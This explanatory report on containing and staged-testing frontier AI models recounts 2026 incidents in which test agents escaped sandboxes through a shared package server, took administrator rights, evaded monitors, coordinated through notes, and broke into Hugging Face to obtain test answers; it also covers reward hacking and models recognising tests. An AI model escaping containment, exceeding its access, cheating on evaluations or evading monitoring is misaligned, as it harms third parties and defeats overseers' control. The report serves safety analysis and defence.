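Encryption does little about the second danger. A model has to run to be trained or tested, so the company decrypts the weights and gives the model a computer to work on. The two aims still overlap, because a network with no route out hinders both thieves and misbehaving models, and a model that breaks into the company's systems may find the passwords that protect the weights.

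### Keeping a running model in

An agent learning to repair software, for example, needs somewhere to run code, and it often needs to install packages or look something up. The developer provides these in a sandbox and puts several kinds of barrier around it.

Workload isolation separates each run from other runs and from the machine it runs on. A container, the lighter method, is a partitioned area that shares the core of the operating system with other containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and is harder to break out of. Network isolation limits which other machines the sandbox can contact, and in the strictest case it blocks the internet. Limiting privileges gives each program only the permissions its task requires, so an agent that takes over one program gains little.

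Monitoring blocks nothing by itself, so it is useful only if somebody can stop the run and does so in time. Some monitors check the network for odd traffic. Others check the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, for signs of planned cheating or break-ins.

### The arithmetic of several barriers

Suppose a sandbox, a network control and a monitoring system each fail in 5% of the runs in which a model tries to escape. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of those runs, or 1 in 8,000.

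If 10% of each barrier's failures have a common cause, such as one stolen administrator password that opens all three, that cause occurs in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of runs. The other failures are still independent. Each has probability 0.045, so all three coincide with probability 0.045³, or about 0.00009. In total, all three barriers fail together in about 0.0051 of runs, or once in 200, which is about 40 times as often as before.

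Almost all of that figure comes from the common cause, so adding barriers hardly helps. A fourth barrier like the others would lower the total only from 0.00509 to 0.00500. Cutting the common-cause share from 10% to 1% instead would lower the total to about 0.0006.

The percentages are only illustrative. Engineers can estimate such rates for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but a capable agent is harder to model because it deliberately tries one route after another. A single flaw that opens several barriers is the most useful kind it can find, so the real common-cause share may be higher than an estimate based on accidental faults.

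Containment barriers should be independent, so that no single flaw, password or mistake opens two of them. Two network controls running the same software may share a bug, and anyone who steals credentials that both accept can get past both. The sandboxed agent must not be able to alter the program that enforces a network rule or reach the monitor's records. People can also cause several barriers to fail at once, for example when one tired on-call engineer interprets every alert.

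OpenAI adopted much of this reasoning after its own barriers failed. In its technical report on the failure, it concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that companies should assume a model may attack the controls. It also warned that checking the barriers once is not enough, because small changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

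### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws and build working attacks on them. The agents taking the test ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage.

Each run of the test had its own container without direct internet access, and OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Agents got software packages from an internal server that fetched and stored copies of public ones. A security tool monitored the research network. But to measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes an OpenAI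 employee as saying that the company closely monitored its internal coding agents but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

Trouble first appeared in May, during training, when agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach began to probe the package server and leave notes on it for other agents. By May 26 some had used the server to get onto the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. On June 26 agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server. The security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

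The agents used the server so heavily that it went down on July 4. OpenAI then found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, removed a password that many runs had shared, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet early the next day. On July 9, one of them took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to connect to the outside. The network controls blocked the connection, so the agent got out through the package server instead, using a flaw unknown to the server's maker.

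The agents were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and 13 they broke in, using login credentials exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of its infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took credentials, copied four private code repositories and downloaded private test material.

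The attack did limited harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the company publishes. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts at four other online services, two of them only to read data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

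Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, and published an account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and was about a separate event in which agents were taking over parts of its research network. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and disclosed them on July 21, although Booth notes that no law required it to.

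The July 19 intrusion adds to the evidence about containment, although it did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the security tool that was monitoring them. In a separate run, agents based on another research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights over the package server. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

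### What the barriers had in common

The package server connected all three layers that an agent was supposed to have to defeat: a sandbox, a network control and a monitoring system. Every sandbox could reach the server, the server could reach the internet, and until July it accepted the same password from many different runs. Agents could also use it to exchange what they had learned. The control that refused the direct connection on July 9 worked, but there was another way out that bypassed it.

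The monitoring layer detected signs of the problem several times, but people decided to carry on. On July 6, about six weeks after colleagues had first seen the agents' messages, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI had also based all its controls on one understanding of what its models could do, so when that understanding became out of date, every layer was weaker than its designers believed.

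The risk grows with the number of attempts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. If each task gave the agents one separate chance to escape, and the three barriers failed independently at the illustrative rates above, the probability that all three would fail on the same attempt at least once in a full run would be about 11%. With the 10% common-cause share, it rises to about 99%. The attempts were not really separate, because an agent that found a route could tell the others.

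The test itself gave the agents a reason to look. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. Training had encouraged the habit by sometimes rewarding agents for finding an answer by a forbidden route, and in one of the research model's training runs, their probing of the surrounding systems increased over time. OpenAI noticed a similar change in another internal model, which often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox after it hit a restriction. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and go back to the user.

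OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for its products, it found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. It also calculates that its newer chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the cheating was very explicit in the models' chains of thought. But OpenAI built and tuned these checks knowing what had happened, and staff who received an alert in June had let the run continue.

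To test a model's maximum ability, a developer has to remove some of the product safeguards that restrain it, such as refusals. The sandbox and network controls then have to contain the model on their own, just when it is trying hardest to hack something. The developer has no similar reason to turn off monitoring during the test.

### Similar cases at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own past tests. According to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on the year's incidents, Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had entered real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had not stopped the tests at the time they reached outside companies.

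Anthropic had disclosed an earlier case in April. According to Booth, a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from Mythos, a model Anthropic was using internally, and the company realised that the model had gained access it should not have had.

The pattern goes beyond these two companies. In July, a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website during a test and changed its database, 程 reports. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken 19 unauthorised actions online across 10 test runs. It is therefore hard to blame every incident on one company's package server. Even the institute's tests let models act on the open internet.

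When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic had recently found three intrusions of its own. These might have been less serious than OpenAI's, but they show that the guardrails had not prevented all such behaviour.

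### Loss of control or poor security

Experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Some observers told Booth it was the first real instance of the loss of control that AI safety researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if a company could not contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a more ordinary problem. She called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and pointed out that an environment connected to a package service was never sealed. Khlaaf used to audit systems such as those in nuclear plants, which are often "air-gapped", meaning they have no physical connection to the internet.

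Good evidence supports the charge of poor security. Many runs shared a password. Staff saw agents on the internet in May and suspected them again in June, but the tests resumed in July before anyone understood how the agents were cooperating. Agents found with administrator rights had access to a rebuilt server two days later, which a security team would hardly have allowed a human intruder.

But weak barriers explain only how the agents got out, not why they looked for a way out or broke into another company to improve their test scores. An ordinary program in the same sandbox would have done neither. Nobody instructed the agents to do this, and for days nobody at OpenAI knew that they had. In that sense OpenAI lost control of them, but it could still stop them, because the agents stayed on its machines and the runs ended when staff shut them down.

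The two accounts lead to different remedies only if better security would be enough. Khlaaf's position implies that developers should first do what other hazardous industries already do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agrees that containment needs to be stronger but also wants to prepare for models that can escape even best-practice containment. The OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the escape routes it finds, but it is "impossible to patch every single thing" a creative AI can do. That is a good argument for removing connections altogether, as OpenAI later largely did.

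### The pause and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI first took emergency measures, blocking ExploitGym and cutting most of the research environment's outgoing traffic on July 20. It later removed the package server from that environment. It also halted runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. By July 25 it had stopped all work on the research model. It encrypted the model's weights and locked them away.

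The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced on August 18 covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so it can also learn to cheat. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had made them more urgent.

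OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run when it announced the pause. It was using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards, and it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest one.

OpenAI's new rules require a stronger sandbox for any run that executes code written by a model. High-risk runs have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, so that breaking into a single program or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent permissions. These changes address the common causes of the July incidents.

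The monitoring now works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. OpenAI applies this to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools.

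It estimates that monitoring AI agents adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run them, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. That is a heavy burden for a company short of processors, and a competitor that skips the monitoring can use the same capacity for training.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the run.

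Under the rule, the staff on call need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it and did not think they had one. Half an hour is still a long time for agents that took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in half a day, so the rule limits the damage more than it prevents an escape. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

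### Training without the internet

The new controls failed within five weeks. According to 程, a model in training got through a gap in the network settings on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

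The lapse was much smaller than July's, and OpenAI responded far more quickly. But in August it had designed its controls so that no single compromise would open a route to the internet, and one wrong setting had now opened one, so OpenAI decided to remove the route. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an approach in which frontier models are trained and tested offline.

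Agents still have to learn how to search and use websites, which is harder without an Internet connection. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI gives models a stored copy of the web to use instead of the live one. The company indexes and saves many pages in advance. Agents can search and read them, but nothing they do there can affect a real website. The copy is less like the conditions the model will eventually work in, where pages change and other people respond.

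The offline training machines were still connected to some services that OpenAI had kept after July for measurements, activity logs and identity checks. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack the environment, and they found flaws in nearly all of those services that gave them limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The agents also broke out of virtual machines that OpenAI had specially strengthened, and found ways to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks through shared hardware and storage.

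Before training resumed, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software relies on, and its developers issued new versions after OpenAI reported the flaw. The exercise is the best evidence so far that testing containment with capable agents works, because it uncovered serious flaws before a model in training could use them. It also gives reason to doubt barriers that passed earlier checks, because agents got through virtual machines and internal services, which are both standard security measures.

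A further risk of using AI to guard AI is that a red team of agents may overlook the same things as the model it is supposed to contain, particularly if both come from the same training. This would be a common cause of failure that a network diagram would not show. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

Outside testers provide some protection against shared blind spots. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they reported in October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised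 activity by its agents.

OpenAI has also changed how it decides whether to continue training. On September 28, during the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

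On November 18 OpenAI combined its measures into a three-stage scheme. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the stages as research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research the main protection is the sandbox. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on November 9, according to its news page *Safety*.

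The 35 seconds are measured from when the order is given. In July, deciding to give the order took longer than carrying it out, so the automatic stop matters more than the speed of the switch. The automatic stop removes the decision from people who might explain an alert away, at least for the one boundary that a machine can check reliably.

The later stages can't depend on isolation as much. A model that OpenAI's staff use for real work needs access to real code and systems, so in internal deployment the company relies on alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour. In external deployment, it also has to guard against misuse by customers and against rare misbehaviour that can add up to many incidents when millions of people use the model.

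## Staged testing and what each stage must show

OpenAI's three-stage scheme lists the protections a model has during research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company also needs a basis for deciding when to move a model from one stage to the next. Staged testing provides that basis by testing the model under increasing exposure and requiring each stage to meet stated conditions before the next begins.

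A developer that tests a model only once, shortly before launch, learns too late about dangers that arise during training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A single test also can't reveal failures too rare to appear in a few thousand trials. Developers with published policies therefore plan to test repeatedly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve companies, found that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after it.

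### From forecast to general release

Companies divide the process differently, but the main stages for a current frontier model are roughly these.

| Stage | Question | Main evidence | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | How capable might the model become, and will the safeguards be ready? | Smaller training runs; trends across earlier models | The model will probably pass a capability threshold before its safeguards exist |
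| Tests during training | Is the model learning dangerous skills or bad habits? | Tests on saved copies; records of its behaviour on training tasks | A score above the warning level, or attempts to get around restrictions |
| Internal deployment | Can staff give it real work without it exceeding its permissions? | Monitoring of that work | Serious misbehaviour that earlier tests missed |
| Outside testing | Can people who did not build the model defeat its safeguards? | Independent evaluations and red-teaming | A serious flaw that the developer has not fixed |
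| Limited pilot | Do customers bring out failures that staff and testers did not? | Failure rates, complaints, monitoring | A failure rate above the limit set beforehand |
| General release | Do misuse and rare failures stay within the predicted range? | Continued monitoring; incident reports | A failure serious enough to restrict or withdraw the model |

The company has to write down the stopping conditions before the results arrive. Otherwise staff can find a reason to continue after almost any result, and the stage only delays the release.

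To forecast how a planned model will perform, a developer trains several smaller models, measures how performance improves with size, and extrapolates. This works better for overall performance than for a particular skill, which can improve suddenly, so the developer has to check the forecast during training. OpenAI's original framework required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more hardware. Under that rule, a run with ten times the effective compute of the last one would include at least three rounds of tests, at two, four and eight times the last run's level.

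Behaviour during training can be as informative as a formal test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had probed the package server in May, while OpenAI was still training them.

Outside testers can find more when they have more access than a real attacker would. In 2025 the UK institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning and switched off some protections so they could attack others separately. The testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. By the end, testers needed sophisticated methods to develop an attack that beat the whole system, and they set off so many warnings along the way that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they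 succeeded.

In practice the stages overlap. CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but red-teamed it after release. CAISI found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker until the testers combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker remote control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but customers had already been using the product with those flaws.

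General release counts as a stage only if the company can still restrict or withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

### Internal deployment is already an exposure

A model that only the company's staff can use is already doing real work, often with more freedom than customers will allow it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that an internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one, and that the company may use it for its most valuable work, such as automating AI research. They also expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them.

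AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of agent interactions, and that OpenAI's internal coding agents can reach company systems and inspect safeguards. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 interactions would occur at least a hundred times across that many interactions.

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes misbehaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed, including working around security restrictions. In one internal evaluation, the model got out of its sandbox and posted its results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. No harm resulted, but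 the incident shows that a model used only internally can affect the outside world in ways its developer can't reverse.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. The company then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

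The stage worked as it should: a small exposure revealed a problem, OpenAI stopped, and it turned the problem into a test for later models. But the recreated situations came from failures the company already knew about, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure.

If staff use an internal model to write training data or grade another model's answers, its mistakes or unwanted aims may also affect the next model. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend that companies be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model and remove the effects if necessary, 凤凰网 reports.

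Formal rules still cover internal use less fully than public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only in some cases involving the risk that a model might get around oversight. Stix and colleagues recommend testing every highly advanced model before internal use for signs that it covertly pursues its own aims, and giving staff different levels of access according to need. Anthropic's 2023 policy required protecting model weights from theft, but this does not control what the model does for the staff who use it.

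### Drawing out a model's full ability

To design a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers start with a way of causing harm and identify the skills that people usually fail for lack of. They then give the model tasks that require those skills. For biology, testers can also compare two groups of people doing harmless laboratory work, one with the model and the other with only the internet. The difference in their performance estimates how much the model helps.

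A low score may show that the model lacks a skill, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about weapons might score zero on a test of weapons knowledge. The knowledge would still be in the weights, and a jailbreak or further training could expose it. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version with fewer of the guardrails that make a model refuse. They may also train it further on the dangerous skill, give it the tools an attacker would have and try different instructions.

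The number of attempts also matters. If a model breaks into a test system in 5% of its attempts, a test with only one attempt will probably miss this ability. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The 92% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can check the result and try again.

OpenAI's original framework required the company to test the specially trained model before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows how dangerous the model is without safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards reduce that danger. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes such evaluations as a guide to release conditions and safeguard design. A model might, for example, be safe enough for monitored use by known customers but not for anonymous use.

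### Leaving a margin

Even a thorough test measures only what a model can do with the tools available at the time. The model's abilities can grow after release as people find better instructions, add more training or build better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. A developer therefore has to act before the model reaches the capability threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 80% on a set of hacking tasks. Scores have been rising by five percentage points a month, the next test is three months away, and better scaffolding might add ten points. The warning level should be at most 80 − 15 − 10 = 55%. A model that scores 60% is below the threshold but above the warning level, so the developer should start adding safeguards now.

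*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Its hypothetical developer allows for a year of improvements in instructions and scaffolding, and for further training that uses more than 10% of the original training compute. The developer must assess the model's safety again once the improvements exceed that allowance.

A wide margin makes the developer apply costly safeguards to some models that don't need them. A narrow margin relies on accurate forecasts, and the developer may not discover that a forecast was wrong until the model has passed the threshold.

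### What clean trials and pilots can prove

Developers also want to know how often a model fails in ordinary use. A test with no failures is more reassuring the larger it is.

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

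After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times, that rate would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the trials can't establish that.

A pilot faces the same arithmetic. The table shows what happens with a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

| Conversations in the pilot | Chance that the fault appears | Expected occurrences | Upper bound for any fault that never appears |
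|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10% | 0.1 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | About 63% | 1 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 10 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The larger pilot is almost certain to reveal the fault, but it will also let the fault occur about ten times. That is acceptable if the fault is a wrong recipe. If the fault is deleting a customer's files, about ten people will lose their work. If the model could help someone start an epidemic, developers should not use a pilot to find out how often it does so.

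Starting small limits the harm from more common faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will almost certainly appear in a pilot of 10,000 conversations, typically about ten times. If the company had started with a million, the same fault might have occurred about 1,000 times, unless the company noticed and stopped early. Each stage should therefore be large enough to find new faults but small enough that the company can accept the harm those faults cause.

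These figures assume that the company notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, the million-conversation pilot has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, the same as a pilot of 100,000 with perfect monitoring. Better monitoring can therefore replace some of the exposure. The trials must also resemble later use. Ten thousand conversations with programmers may reveal little about how the model treats distressed teenagers, and attackers don't behave like a random sample, because they search for the rare request that works. Finally, clean trials count only for the version tested, so if engineers retrain the model to fix a fault, they can't simply add the old trials to the new ones.

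### Safety cases

Observation alone can't establish that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if a model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of that size from experience would take about 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to combine test results with reasoning about why a disaster would not happen. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that others can check it.

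A safety case has four parts. The scope describes the system, who can use it and under what conditions. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, such as the limit on deaths given above. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports each step of the arguments. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise.

The method spread after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question the older approach in industries such as energy and transport. Companies had mainly shown that their designs followed set rules, which critics thought gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system.

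The simplest argument that a weaker AI model is safe is that it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This is called an inability argument, and dangerous-capability evaluations provide the evidence for it. The argument fails once a model can do the dangerous tasks being tested. For example, OpenAI could no longer rely on it for Astra in cybersecurity once preliminary evidence in August suggested that the model might meet the Critical threshold. A developer must then argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm, and both claims are harder to test.

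OpenAI's September guidelines extend safety cases to training runs, so a case can stop a dangerous model from becoming more capable. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese account of the guidelines, describes what such a case should include.

For a run that trains an agent to write software, the team must first show that the training is unlikely to teach bad habits. AI agents search the tasks for flaws that would let the model earn rewards by cheating, people review the data, and researchers check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The team must then show that the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure are secure, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. It also needs monitoring sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run pauses automatically.

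Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a flaw that may invalidate the case, the company should activate a plan to pause every affected run.

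Requiring a dissenting report is particularly useful because a team that has spent months on a model may not see the weak points in its own argument. The separate vetoes also make it easier to stop than to continue. However, all the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to succeed, which could weaken every review at once. OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations when it published them.

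Even in older industries, there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues found that most practitioners consider them effective, but that few studies have tested this and critics warn of false assurance. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about applying safety cases to frontier AI "nascent".

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually assess a system in a specified environment and focus on its intended use. A train runs on known tracks, but people can give a general-purpose model almost any task, and deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers. Long argues that applying these engineering methods soon raises unsolved scientific questions about advanced AI.

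Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to approve, he says, and companies might continue dangerously with official approval. This is a serious objection to treating an approved safety case as permission to proceed. It is a weaker objection to using safety cases to find mistakes, since a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

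### Tests, real use and models that know the difference

Testers often write unusually difficult or dangerous requests to provoke failures. These tests can show how a model behaves under attack, but they are poor guides to how often it will fail in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict that rate at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and automated graders checked it for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers used the same graders on real conversations to check their predictions.

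They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for a standard set of difficult prompts. Overall, the simulation did not beat the simple assumption that each failure rate would stay the same as in the previous model, although it usually did better where rates had changed substantially.

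It also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce.

The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in about 0.003% of replies, or 3 in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 trials without a fault. At that rate a fault could still occur 30,000 times in a billion replies, so the method makes a pilot safer but can't replace it.

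Models also sometimes recognise tests and may behave better in them. Extra trials don't solve this, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass a million trials and still fail regularly in deployment. The rule of three holds only if the model behaves the same way in trials as in use, so it doesn't apply to such a model.

Real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is in a test. In the simulation, models judged that they were being tested about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. This is good evidence for everyday chat, but the main experiments excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools have to respond as real websites and databases would. Williams and colleagues report promising results from imitating those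 tools, but they still consider traditional tests crucial for severe dangers that seldom arise in ordinary conversations.

### Slow studies and deadlines

Careful studies, such as the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, may not finish until the developer has built a more capable model. With a wide margin, the developer can apply safeguards while the study is still running. Testers can also work with the company continuously instead of starting again at each launch. OpenAI concluded from its work with the British and American institutes that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than one-off tests before release.

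OpenAI has since invited outside assessors into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the first participants. They assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who already know the systems can start work on a new model sooner, but they can't shorten an experiment in which volunteers spend weeks learning to grow cells.

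Westover would instead slow the models down, in part through a temporary law preventing companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. This would give testers more time before a new model could help build its successor. He argues that waiting for evidence of danger before stopping is like driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also acknowledges that if safety cases held companies back for too long, an adversary might build powerful AI first, and people would wait longer for the benefits.

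Deadlines can undermine a good sequence of tests even when there is time to run it. Months before OpenAI's agents broke out, two employees warned executives that security was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

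The September guidelines are meant to change those incentives. The leaders responsible for a training run are also responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. That may help, although the same leaders presumably also benefit when a model is released on time. The automatic pause is a stronger protection because it takes effect without anyone having to argue against the schedule, but it applies only to unanswered alerts. If a slow study is unfinished on the planned release date, the company's leaders still have to decide whether to wait.

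## Gated deployment: who gets a model, and when

Gated deployment means giving a model to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. It gives leaders with an unfinished study an option between releasing the model to everyone and holding it back. Each gate has four parts: a defined group of users, a condition for letting in the next group, someone who decides whether the condition holds, and a way to reverse the release if it goes wrong.

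A launch can happen in stages without any gates, meaning that a bad safety result would not stop the next stage. A company that opens a model to one country in March and another in April, whatever happens in between, has only delayed the second release. A waiting list admits people as server capacity becomes available. A marketing preview gives early access to customers whose praise the company wants for a launch it has already scheduled.

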